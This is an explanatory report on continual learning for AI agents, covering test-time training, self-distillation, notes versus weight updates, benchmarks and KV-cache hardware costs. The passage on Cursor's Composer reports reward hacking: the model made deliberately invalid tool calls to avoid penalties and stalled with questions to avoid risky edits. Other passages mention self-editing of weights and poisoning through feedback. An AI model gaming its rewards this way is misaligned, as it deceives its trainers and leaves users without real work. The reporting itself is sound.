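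The changes are also usually temporary. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) distinguishes "fast weights", which belong to one sequence of text, from the "slow" pretrained weights, which stay fixed. A model that discards its fast weights after each run can adapt during a months-long run but keeps none of those changes for the next one.

Agents complicate this because much of what they read is their own output. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026) describes a loop in which a model generates text, trains on it, and then uses the changed weights to help generate the next text. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *No Time Like the Present*, found that this training helps while an agent keeps encountering new information. When the agent is stuck, it trains repeatedly on nearly identical text and can drift further off course.

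Their remedy gives less weight to phrases that appeared in earlier updates. It raised success by up to 5.0 percentage points on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and by up to 4.9 points on SWE-bench Lite, a set of software bugs. It used up to 1.9 times the resources of running without updates. Most of the gains came on tasks the models could already do but lost track of over long attempts. Wang and colleagues conclude that the method mainly preserves existing ability and adds little that is new.

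### Turning context into weights

A model often does much better with a worked example in its context window. Distillation trains it to do as well without the example. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses one model in two roles. The "student" answers a question without the example. The "teacher", which has the example in its context, then assigns a probability to each possible next token at every point in the student's answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

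They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, and compared it with ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the example answers directly. The "old skills" column shows the average score on six general benchmarks, on which the original model averaged 65.5.

| New skill | Method | Score on new skill, before → after | Old skills after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | Fine-tuning | 32.1 → 66.2 | 53.4 |
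| Chemistry questions | Self-distillation | 32.1 → 70.2 | 64.5 |
| Using software tools | Fine-tuning | 42.9 → 63.2 | 56.0 |
| Using software tools | Self-distillation | 42.9 → 70.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | Fine-tuning | 30.1 → 35.5 | 60.2 |
| Medical questions | Self-distillation | 30.1 → 40.2 | 65.4 |

Self-distillation learned more and forgot much less than fine-tuning in all three cases. A single model also learned the three skills in sequence without losing the earlier ones. However, the averages hide a significant loss in instruction following, which an agent especially needs if it has been told to leave the test images alone. After the chemistry training, the score for following instructions fell from 74.3 to 66.8 with self-distillation, and to 35.3 with fine-tuning.

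The method could also teach facts. After training on articles about natural disasters of 2025, which the original model had no information about, the model answered 89% of questions fully correctly. The original model scored 91% when given the right article. But reaching 89% required giving the teacher both the article and a worked answer to each training question. When the teacher had the article alone, the trained model scored 75%.

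Self-distillation took about 2.5 times the computation of ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. It also depends on how well the model uses examples. A model with three billion weights did worse with self-distillation than with fine-tuning, while one with 14 billion did seven points better.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) suggests that learning from its own answers protects a model's old skills because it changes the model's behaviour less. The study compared fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which also trains a model on its own attempts, in language models with three billion weights. The models learned the new tasks with both methods, but only fine-tuning caused substantial forgetting. The study then examined the effect in a small network that had to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, where any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even one.

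Suppose the network sees a 4 and originally answers "4" with a probability of 60%, "2" with 30% and "7" with 10%. Reinforcement learning rewards either even answer, so it might end at 66%, 33% and 1%. Fine-tuning on labels that happen to say "2" might end at 1%, 98% and 1%. Both networks are now 99% accurate. A standard measure of how far the probabilities have moved is the KL divergence:

KL = the sum, over all answers, of old probability × ln(old probability / new probability)

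The divergence is about 0.14 in the first case and 2.33 in the second. In the experiments with small networks, the divergence measured on the new task predicted almost all of the difference in forgetting between training runs. The relationship was weaker for language models but still fairly strong. Fine-tuning on labels chosen to keep the divergence as low as possible caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the labels seem to matter more than the type of training.

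### Continual backpropagation and direct edits

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks the standard training algorithm causes catastrophic forgetting, which he calls "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Sutton and Khurram Javed, who co-founded the company Oak Lab, want every weight to have its own step size, which the model learns during training. Most weights would then barely change when a new example arrives.

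They would combine this with continual backpropagation. Backpropagation is the usual way to work out how each weight should change. The continual version also keeps adding new units with random weights, and further training makes use of the ones that help. A network trained for a long time can become worse at learning anything new, and the new units mainly address this problem rather than forgetting.

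The two-weight example shows how these ideas could work together. Suppose w₁ now has a tiny step size, and a new unit happens to respond only to ordinary chips. Training can give that unit a weight of 2. The prediction for ordinary chips then becomes 1 + 2 = 3, while the prediction for fast chips stays at 2.

Javed thinks developers would have to train a new foundation model from scratch to use these algorithms, rather than apply them to an existing one, because the step sizes have to develop along with the knowledge. That would be very expensive. Sutton hopes to combine the components over the next couple of years. No one has yet done this with a large language model, so the "totally curable" claim remains unproven.

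Some models can now edit weights directly, without training. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an open model with 27 billion weights that received its own weights, a set of graded maths problems and a workspace for testing changes. Its best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Over eight sessions it submitted three edits and withdrew five. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. In a separate experiment, GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised that model's score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%.

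### Knowing what to learn from

The model that edited its own weights was given maths problems with known answers, self-distillation used expert demonstrations, and reinforcement learning needs a reward. An agent in the middle of a real job often has none of these.

At one step a minute, the ten-day reproduction takes 14,400 steps and may end in a single verdict. A verdict of failure doesn't show which steps to discourage, and an agent that judges its own run may be too generous. In simulated training, developers can have a model attempt the same task many times and compare the results. They can't do that with a live job once the files have changed and the chip time has been used. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, their account of Cursor's system, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing the agent.

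An agent's experience can also include false information. If the agent copies a learning rate of 0.5 from a careless forum post into its notes, someone can find the note and delete it, but the mistake is much harder to remove once training has spread it across many weights. An attacker could also plant false information. Transformer suggests that if a model learned from every piece of user feedback, bad actors could easily teach it to be racist.

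Even accurate feedback can train a model to behave badly. Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on signals such as whether users keep its edits. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

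User reactions are noisy too, and Jackson and colleagues say they need large batches to make progress. In one comparison, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%. If that was a rise from 80% to about 81.8%, detecting it reliably would take nearly 8,000 edits from each version of the model. Cursor can collect that many from its users, but a single agent on a ten-day run can't.

Longer runs make feedback even rarer. Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to return to the user only every few hours, or less often. They also expect the feedback to be clearer, because the user will be judging a finished result.

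For now, people decide what models learn from. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, a March 2026 paper by Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, describes how human experts collect the data, design the training and rebuild models that fail in new situations, according to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own*. The paper proposes a separate control system to manage the learning instead. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that a model with human-level learning would have to gather its own training data and work out what problem it was solving, and that nobody had yet demonstrated this.

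### What developers have put into use

Companies change weights after a model's first release in several ways, and most of them don't involve a model learning during a run.

| Kind of update | Whose experience it uses | When the weights change | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model release | Whatever data the developer selects | When the developer releases a new version | Standard practice |
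| Customer fine-tuning | Examples that a customer supplies | When the customer orders a training job | On sale, for example for Google's Gemini models |
| Scheduled retraining on usage | Many users' sessions | As often as every five hours | In use at Cursor |
| Test-time training | The current run | While the run continues | Research |

Cursor is the clearest case of frequent learning from use. It first applied the method to Tab, its autocomplete model, and then to Composer. Cursor described the Composer system in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, runs its tests and releases the new version if the results are good. In the comparison mentioned above, dissatisfied replies from users also fell by 3.13%.

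Javed accepts that Cursor's method is continual learning but considers it inefficient. In Sequoia Capital's interview, Javed says someone who wants to teach a model something specific shouldn't have to compete with 100,000 other users. Cursor pools examples from its users partly because an update from a single example would damage the model's earlier knowledge. Teaching one user's copy would also require separate weights for that user, which a later section on hardware covers.

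During the ten-day reproduction, Cursor could release up to 48 new versions of Composer. An agent whose harness switched to each new version would finish with different weights, but its own run would have contributed almost nothing to them. It might be better at coding in general but still test its code too narrowly on this job. The next section covers whether such an agent needs weight updates at all or could manage with better notes.

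### When the tested model is no longer the model in use

Developers and outside testers usually examine a model before its release, on the assumption that the public will use the same weights. Frequent updates break that assumption. The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at Davos in 2026 that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid if models keep learning after deployment, Transformer reported. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, told the company's magazine that people rely on static weights because a model that worked yesterday should work today, whereas one that keeps learning could behave differently for different users.

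Updating a model's weights can unintentionally make it less safe. Hou and colleagues cite results from the TRACE benchmark, in which training a model on a series of new tasks weakened its safety training, its ability to follow instructions and its general ability. Composer learned to make deliberately broken tool calls from training on live feedback, so tests run before that training could not have caught them.

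Cursor reruns its tests before every release, which is sensible for a coding tool but harder to do when tests are slow. A developer that released a new version every five hours would produce about 1,750 versions a year. If an outside safety test took two weeks, the model it tested would be 67 versions old by the time the test finished.

Small losses can also add up. If each check allows a drop of half a point from the previous version, a model could lose ten points over 20 releases without failing a check. Also comparing each version with the original would prevent this, at least for the abilities that the tests measure.

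The Rio Times reports that the researchers who had a 27-billion-weight model edit itself want a person to approve every self-made model. That is practical for a few edits a month. But an agent that processed 2,000 tokens a minute and updated its weights every 1,000 tokens would make 28,800 updates in ten days. A person could realistically approve only the updating method beforehand, or the final weights if someone wanted to keep them. Testing only the starting weights would reveal little about how the agent behaves on day eight, so testers would have to run long trials and examine the agent at the end.

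## Can written notes and long contexts replace weight updates?

Written notes and long contexts can already replace weight updates in many cases where an agent has to learn facts, rules or procedures. It is less clear whether they can teach skills that people struggle to put into words. Agents in 2026 also improved only modestly with experience, even on a test designed to reward learning from it.

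### Why Patel thinks agents must learn on the job

The best-known case for on-the-job learning is *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, by the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025). Patel spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. They did these jobs passably from the start and never got better. A human editor improves by noticing what the audience likes, but a user can only rewrite a model's instructions.

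Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one try. After each student makes a mistake and goes home, the teacher writes down what went wrong and gives the notes to the next one. No beginner will play well just from reading the notes, however good the notes become.

Models adapt within a session. After Patel rewrote a few paragraphs of an essay, the model made good suggestions for the next ones, but by the end of the session it had lost what it had learned. Compaction, which summarizes the session, didn't preserve enough of it. Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement that had taken a lot of work because the summary left out the reason for the change.

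In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel added that a model can't learn from more and more users by storing everything in an ever-growing KV cache. People compress what they learn, which helps them apply it to new cases, whereas a context window keeps the raw text. Patel also estimates that labs spend 30% to 50% of their computing power on inference, and complains that this work does almost nothing to improve the model. (Cursor's retraining on its users' sessions is an exception.)

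The KV-cache argument is strong against a single model that is supposed to learn from everyone. If 100,000 users each contributed a 200-token lesson, the lessons would fill a million-token window 20 times. The argument is much weaker against an agent on one long run, which needs only the lessons from its own job and can keep them in files until they are relevant.

### The replies

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks continual learning is a distraction. Transformer quotes him calling it "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe" and predicting that larger systems will be indistinguishable from human learners anyway. According to *do we need models to be continuous learners?*, a blogger's summary of the exchange, Lambert also compares AI to a Boeing 747, which flies without flapping its wings. Similarly, an AI system might improve at a job without learning as people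 do. The analogy shows that a substitute for human learning could exist, but not that written notes are good enough.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies to Patel in much more detail in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He argues that a saxophone teacher with an AI student could give it millions of tokens of notes, rewind it to exactly the same mental state, and try again as often as necessary. The student could also write software, and Mowshowitz is confident that, with enough work, he could write a program that makes a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly. For the essays, Patel could start each session with a set of edited examples. The forgotten improvement could go in a code comment, where the agent would see it before changing anything.

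Mowshowitz also thinks the comparison with employees is unfair. Companies may train people for years before profiting from their work, and hardly anyone has put that much effort into training an AI tool for one job.

In a reply reprinted in Mowshowitz's article, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt agrees with much of Patel's essay but thinks weight updates could work more like human learning than Patel thinks. People probably learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and reinforcement learning could do the same. Current models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but Greenblatt sees these as differences of degree.

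Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that some evidence suggested continual learning was "another of those problems that is not as difficult as it seems", Transformer reports. He has access to unpublished research, but outsiders can't give his hint much weight.

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a forum essay, makes the case for notes most directly. It argues that context plus memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, even without a theoretical breakthrough. It makes this claim fairly confidently, but describes its proposed training loop as an untested sketch.

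Part of the dispute is over what counts as continual learning. Hou and colleagues include changes to the harness, so by their definition an agent that improves its notes is already learning continually. Patel uses a more practical test: whether, after six months, an AI video editor would understand the channel and its audience as well as a human editor would. In 2025 Patel gave this an even chance by 2032. Mowshowitz was inclined to bet on an earlier date, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave it an even chance by the end of 2028.

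### Would six months of work fit in a context window?

Patel's 2026 essay also includes a strong argument against its own position. People often say that a new employee isn't worth the cost for the first six months. If a context window could hold those six months of experience, a model could access all of it without any change to its weights.

A person works about 1,040 hours in six months. Someone who spent all those hours reading at 250 words, or roughly 330 tokens, a minute would take in about 20 million tokens. An agent adding 2,000 tokens a minute, as in the earlier example, would produce about 125 million over the same hours. A million-token window would have to be 20 to 125 times larger to hold six months of work. Growth on that scale is conceivable, but window sizes have not been rising steadily. According to Transformer, Google's old Gemini 1.5 Pro held about two million tokens,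 twice the limit for Claude Opus 5.5. The estimate also covers only text, and a video editor's six months of work would include a lot of video.

The model would also have to use what it had read. Patel quotes an interview in which Amodei said that a model trained on short contexts may get worse when it has to work with long ones. Patel takes this as a sign that training on short tasks doesn't prepare a model for long ones, but admits that he may be reading too much into the remark. He probably is, because Amodei was talking about the length of the text, and developers can train on longer text if they are willing to pay for it. The tests described earlier are more informative, and their results are mixed. The best models can now find almost any passage in a million tokens, but many still lose track of facts that change.

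A more fundamental objection appears in the comments on the LessWrong post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. On this view, a model reading its context is choosing among explanations it can already represent, so a longer context won't help if the right explanation isn't among them. This would matter a lot for an agent trying to found a new science, but less for one reproducing a machine-learning paper, where most of the ideas are close to ones in its training data.

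### Practice that can't be repeated

Patel asks why AI has improved more slowly at operating ordinary websites and apps than at coding, even though it is easy to check whether an online order went through. One reason is that coding practice is easy to repeat. A developer can make a thousand identical copies of a software project, set a thousand agents to add the same feature, and train on the attempts that worked. A thousand agents can't practise on Amazon's real checkout page, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build imitation websites instead, but this takes a lot of labour.

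Models need this repetition because they learn so little from each example. Patel estimates that models in training learn about a millionth as efficiently as people. Some work, such as an election campaign or a court case, takes months and happens only once, so nobody can change one decision and run it again to see what difference it made.

*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) includes this difficulty in its definition of the goal. The system has to learn throughout one uninterrupted lifetime, with no resets that undo its earlier actions and no signal when one task ends and another begins.

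The AI companies are betting that they can avoid the problem by training a model on enough repeatable tasks. The model may then become good at learning in general and pick up unrepeatable jobs from its context. Patel doubts this but calls it an open empirical question.

For a long run, the argument about practice partly favours notes, because the ten-day reproduction also happens only once. If the agent misses a bug because it tested its code at only one setting, there is far too little data to retrain its weights, but it can write down the lesson immediately. The hard part is writing the right lesson. The agent can usually find the cause of a failed test, but a lost court case might have dozens of causes, and a confident note about the wrong one would make the next case worse.

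### How agents learn by writing

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical method. Before each task, the harness searches a store of lessons for those most similar to the task and adds them to the agent's instructions. After the task, a model judges whether the agent succeeded, without seeing a correct answer. The model then extracts lessons from the attempt, including warnings from failures, and adds them to the store. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a few lines of advice.

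In the reproduction, the lesson might be titled "Test several settings", with the advice to try at least three before moving on because a good result at one setting may hide a bug. The agent would see this lesson again whenever it started writing similar code.

On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, ReasoningBank raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8%, and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 41.7% to 46.3%. On the shopping tasks, adding lessons from failures to those from successes raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 46.5% to 49.7%. The judge was right only 73% of the time, but in simulations the results changed little as its accuracy varied between 70% and 90%. This is encouraging for long runs, where an agent often can't be sure whether it has succeeded.

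*Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), or ACE, keeps lessons in a single "playbook". The model adds, keeps or drops individual entries and never rewrites the whole document, so details aren't lost through repeated summarising. Another method, GEPA, edits the agent's standing instructions by reviewing recent attempts, trying several changes and keeping whichever scores best.

Some agents also improve the way they take notes. In *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), one process revises the procedure for learning from attempts, and another uses that procedure to write the notes. The notes range from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task. A weaker model could use notes written for a stronger one, and the loss of performance was 4% to 7% lower than under earlier methods. This is one advantage of notes over weight updates, because a developer who replaces a model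 can keep its notes but generally can't transfer its weight changes to the new one.

Agents can also save lessons as programs, as Voyager does, or build them into the harness, as the Salesforce agent did when a written rule wasn't enough. The harness can block an action even if the model ignores the written rule.

### Does performance rise with experience?

A high score on a series of tasks doesn't show that an agent learned from them, because it might have done just as well on each task alone. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore ran each agent twice, once with its earlier experience and once without. They measured the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

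gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context window, had a gain of 25.4%. For comparison, an agent that scores 20 out of 100 without experience and 40 with it has a gain of 25%.

The benchmark has six kinds of work, each with a hidden pattern to discover. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with confusing table names, and scores higher for using fewer queries. Halfway through, the database tables change, so some of what it has learned becomes wrong. The table compares agents that kept their full history with agents that carried only their own notes from one step to the next.

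| Model | Gain with full history | Gain with notes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems. Most of their comparisons support this, but Gemini did slightly better with notes, by less than the margin of error. With GPT-5.4, the memory system Mem0 matched the full history, at 20.2%, while ACE gained only 8.6% and cost more than three times as much to run as the full history.

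The gains also varied by task. The best system clearly learned to forecast sales and to map which radio channels were in use, but it learned almost nothing from experience in poker, epidemiology or software. Asawa told Snorkel AI, a company that helped build the benchmark, that coding agents re-explore the same codebase in every new session, whereas a person stops exploring it after a task or two.

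The benchmark didn't test weight updates, so these results don't show that they would do better. The sequences had only tens of tasks, so the results also don't show that an agent could rely on its full history for months. A long run would outgrow the context window and need notes anyway.

*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) is a larger and more recent test, but it is harder to interpret. It has 120 professional jobs with five levels each, and later levels build on the work done in earlier ones. All 17 agents had fixed weights but could keep notes. Even with feedback and a second try, the best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed only 47.7% of the levels and finished 28 of the 120 jobs.

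The low scores don't necessarily mean the agents failed to learn. A submission has to satisfy every item on its checklist, and checklists average 27 items. An agent that met each item 97% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 44% of levels. A failure at level two also counts as a failure at levels three, four and five. According to the paper, isolating the value of retained knowledge would require another run with the agent's memory reset before each job.

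### Do the gains last and transfer?

Asawa and colleagues measured an agent's gain separately just after conditions changed, when it could use only older lessons, and after it had seen the new conditions. Sonnet with notes kept the most from earlier conditions but adapted less well to new ones. GPT-5.4 kept almost nothing, whether it used its full history or ACE. Most of its gains came from seeing the same conditions repeatedly.

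*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) is one of the few studies to compare notes and weight updates directly. It trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, first on using software tools, then on finance questions, then on biology. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared during the biology stage. A version of self-distillation, which changes the weights, was the only method tested that finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

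GEPA carried a single set of instructions from one subject to the next, so this result is weaker evidence for weight updates than it looks. An agent that kept separate files for finance and biology could still use its finance instructions if it opened the right file. Weight updates lack this separation because all subjects share the same weights.

The results were more mixed when facts changed. The researchers taught the same model recent changes to Wikipedia and checked whether it still knew facts that hadn't changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, its score on the unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 with GEPA and from about 0.30 to 0.15 with self-distillation. The model also learned more of the new facts with GEPA than with any other method. But the researchers judged GRPO the most effective method for updating knowledge. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that changes the weights, as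 self-distillation does, and with it the model learned some of the new facts without a similar loss of old ones.

In a test where an agent had to complete chains of actions in an email app, with each step depending on the one before, an ACE playbook raised a larger Qwen model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised a smaller model's success rate from zero to 40%. The models and training data differed, so these results don't show which method is better. Both had very low success rates by ten steps.

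Lessons transfer less well to unfamiliar work. When Ouyang and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on websites from new domains, ReasoningBank raised the share of individual steps the model got right from 31.9% to 36.6%. But the share of whole tasks it completed rose only from 1.0% to 1.6%, so it still failed almost every task even with the lessons.

### Which skills can an agent write down?

Tacit skill is what people can do but can't fully explain. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a biologist who decides whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher at dinner with the biologist said it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel replies that every laboratory prepares its slides differently and a job involves hundreds of such small judgements, so nobody will build a training programme for each.

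A written rule might not capture the biologist's judgement, but notes can contain examples as well as rules. An agent could keep 50 labelled pictures from that laboratory and compare each new dot with them. Mowshowitz's suggestion for the essays works the same way. Whether this is enough needs to be tested for each skill.

There is fairly good evidence that text can supply a model with facts. In the self-distillation experiments described earlier, a model answered questions about recent disasters roughly as well with the right article in its context as after training on the information. Written procedures also transfer well when the new task resembles the old one, as in WebArena.

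The evidence that notes can't carry tacit skill is much weaker. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 gained more from their full history than from their own notes, so the notes were missing something useful, but it may have been ordinary facts the models failed to record rather than tacit skill.

A stock-market test in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* comes closer. The model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether their shares would rise or fall over the next 30 days. Each report contains very little useful information, so a model has to learn faint patterns across many of them. Before training, its accuracy was about 50%. Self-distillation raised accuracy on later years to about 62%, while GEPA and ACE got worse on those years. GEPA had written generic advice about financial analysis.

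We would expect this result if some patterns are too faint to state as rules. But it comes from one noisy test of a small model with its reasoning turned off, and results also got worse with GRPO, which changes the weights too. A better test would give one of the best current models the same experience in three forms: its own notes, its full history and an update to its weights.

The agent in the reproduction can easily write down and follow a rule like "test at least three settings". An experienced researcher also has a sense of which three settings are most likely to expose a bug. The agent could record examples of past bugs, but nobody has shown how many it would need, or whether it would recognise a new case that looked different.

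### Was continual learning solved in 2026?

Near the start of 2026, Transformer reported a prediction by Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" that year. Some of the optimism came from Nested Learning, a Google design in which some weights change quickly and others slowly. Its lead author, Ali Behrouz, doubted that it was enough.

By early December, the public record did not support the prediction. In April, Hassabis still called the problem unsolved. In June, the best agent on Continual Learning Bench achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement. Cursor retrains its model every few hours, but on data pooled from many users. No developer has publicly shown a leading model that reliably learns a particular job by updating its weights as it works. Douglas didn't define "satisfying", and someone who counts good notes as learning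 could point to the ten-day reproduction as a partial success. A lab may also have made progress that it hasn't published.

Patel's forecast of December 2025 has held up better. He predicted that in 2026 labs would probably release something they called continual learning, and that it would be real progress, but that matching people at it could take another five to ten years. Cursor's system roughly fits the first part, although Cursor calls it real-time reinforcement learning. The second part can't be checked yet.

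## What does a long run demand of hardware?

A long run needs chips with enough memory to hold the agent's context, and that memory must be fast enough for the chips to reread the context for every token the agent writes. At late-2026 prices, this requirement seldom prevents a run, but it largely determines how much a run costs and how many runs can proceed at once.

### Reading input and writing output

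Inference has two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, the chip processes new input, such as the output of a tool, and computes the intermediate results that go into the KV cache. It can work on thousands of tokens at once because it already has all of them. In decode, the model writes its reply one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before it, so the chip can't start on the tenth until it has finished the ninth.

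Ma and Patterson explain that the speed of arithmetic often limits prefill, while the speed of memory limits decode. To produce a single token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and in older designs it has to read all of them. Spheron (2026), a company that rents out chips, works through the case of a model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each, or 140 GB. Nvidia's H100 chip reads 3.35 terabytes a second, so each token takes at least 42 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token, at about two operations per weight, would take the same chip only about 0.14 milliseconds. It would therefore spend more than 99% of its time waiting for data. (A real H100 has too little memory for this model, so a provider would split it over several chips. That shortens the wait but leaves the proportions the same.)

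Suppose an agent reads 1,800 tokens of tool output and writes 200 tokens in one cycle of a run. At these speeds, the reading takes about a quarter of a second and the writing more than eight seconds. Faster arithmetic would hardly shorten the cycle. Chip makers have nevertheless improved arithmetic speed much more than memory speed. Ma and Patterson report that from 2012 to 2022, one measure of arithmetic speed on Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold, while memory speed rose 17-fold.

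Providers avoid much of this problem by batching, or serving many agents together. The chip reads the weights once and uses them to produce one token for each agent. But batching doesn't reduce the reading of KV caches (workshop slides from Stanford, 2026), because each agent has its own context and the chip has to read a separate cache for each.

### How large is the KV cache?

For every token in the context, each layer of the model stores a key and a value. The key is a list of numbers that the model uses to judge how relevant the token is to whatever it is writing now, and the value is a list of numbers that carries the token's content. Most models keep several such pairs per layer, called KV heads. With standard attention, the memory needed for one token is:

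bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per number

The 2 is there because each head stores both a key and a value, and the head size is how many numbers are in each. A typical older model with 70 billion weights has 80 layers, 8 KV heads, a head size of 128 and two-byte numbers. That gives 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 328 kB, for one token, which may be just a four-letter word. A million tokens would take 328 GB, more than twice the size of the model itself.

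The cache has to be in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips right next to the processor. An H100 has 80 GB of HBM, so this cache would fill four H100s and part of a fifth. Each chip in Nvidia's 2026 generation, Rubin, has eight stacks of the newest kind. With the 48 GB stacks that Ma and Patterson use in one of their comparisons, a chip would have 384 GB, enough for the cache but not for the weights as well.

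The size of the cache also limits how many agents can share a chip. According to Spheron, an H200 has 141 GB of memory, reads 4.8 terabytes a second and rents for $4.80 an hour. Four of them can hold the older model and either one agent with a million tokens of context or 64 agents with 20,000 tokens each.

| | One agent, 1,000,000 tokens | 64 agents, 20,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| Weights read for each step | 140 GB | 140 GB |
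| Caches read for each step | 328 GB | 419 GB |
| Shortest time per step | 24 ms | 29 ms |
| Tokens per second, all agents | 41 | 2,200 |
| Rent per million tokens written | $130 | $2.40 |

These are best cases, since they leave out prefill and assume that the chips always read at full speed. By these estimates, a token from this model costs over fifty times as much at the end of a very long context as it does with a short one, mostly because the agent is then the only one using the chips.

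### How newer models shrink the cache

That calculation was roughly right for the models of a few years ago but is badly wrong for some current ones. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes an open-weight model, released in September, that accepts a million tokens and stores 890 bytes for each. The report also compares the model with earlier ones from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which lets us estimate their cache sizes.

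| Model | Cache per token | Cache for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Older model with 70 billion weights | 328 kB | 328 GB |
| DeepSeek-V1 | 389 kB | 389 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3.6 kB | 3.6 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.89 kB | 0.89 GB |

(The figures for a million tokens are only for comparison, since the older models couldn't accept that much text.)

DeepSeek's designers reduced several terms of the formula at once. The model compresses neighbouring tokens into shared entries, so it stores fewer entries. Many of its 40 layers reuse the cache of an earlier layer. It also stores each number in about four bits instead of sixteen. The previous generation, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), had already cut the cache to about 2% of what a standard design with 8 KV heads would need at a million tokens.

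The model also reads less of its cache. For each new token, it reads only the entries that a quick index rates most relevant, plus a short stretch of recent text kept in more detail. As a result, the computation needed to write one token rises by only about a quarter as the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million.

Some of these savings are approximations, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that they reduce accuracy very little. It also reports that the model still trails much larger ones on scientific work that requires expert knowledge, so the most efficient long context doesn't come with the most capable model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the cache sizes of their best models, so outsiders can't tell how much those caches have shrunk. A small cache also doesn't help a model keep track of changing facts, the task on which long contexts did worst in the tests described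 earlier.

DeepSeek designed the model to need less computation, storage and data transfer. Its technical report describes these demands as the main obstacle to cheaper deployment. The savings may not free many chips, though, because lower costs encourage more use. If a context costs a quarter as much to hold, a company may run four times as many agents.

### What it costs to resend the history

Because the harness resends the accumulated text with every call, a run of 1,000 cycles that each add 2,000 tokens sends

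2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 1,000) ≈ 1 billion tokens

although the agent has produced and read only two million different ones. With a cache, the chip processes each of those two million once and looks up the rest, so it does one five-hundredth of the prefill.

The billion assumes a context window of two million tokens, which is larger than most. The total is the number of cycles multiplied by the average context length. If the harness compacts at one million tokens, the average is half a million and the total falls to about 500 million. If it compacts at 200,000, the total is about 100 million. Compaction therefore saves money as well as space, but it can lose the kinds of instructions and corrections described earlier.

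Caching reduces the customer's bill much less than it reduces prefill. Suppose a provider charges $1 per million tokens for new input and a tenth of that for cached input. The billion tokens would cost about $1,000 without caching. With caching, the two million new tokens cost $2 and the rest cost about $100. The charge for cached tokens is reasonable because the provider still has to store the cache and the chip still has to read it.

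Caching is also easy to break. A provider can normally reuse stored results only up to the point where the new text first differs from the old. If a harness puts the current time at the top of the instructions, each call differs from the last near the start, and the chip has to process almost all of the context again.

### Where the cache goes while the agent waits

An agent that starts an eight-hour training job has nothing to do until it ends. Keeping its cache in HBM meanwhile would waste the provider's most expensive memory, so providers move the cache to cheaper memory and bring it back later. This table uses Ma and Patterson's rough figures for each kind of memory and shows how long a cache would take to read from each.

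| Memory | Capacity | Read speed | 328 GB cache | 0.89 GB cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
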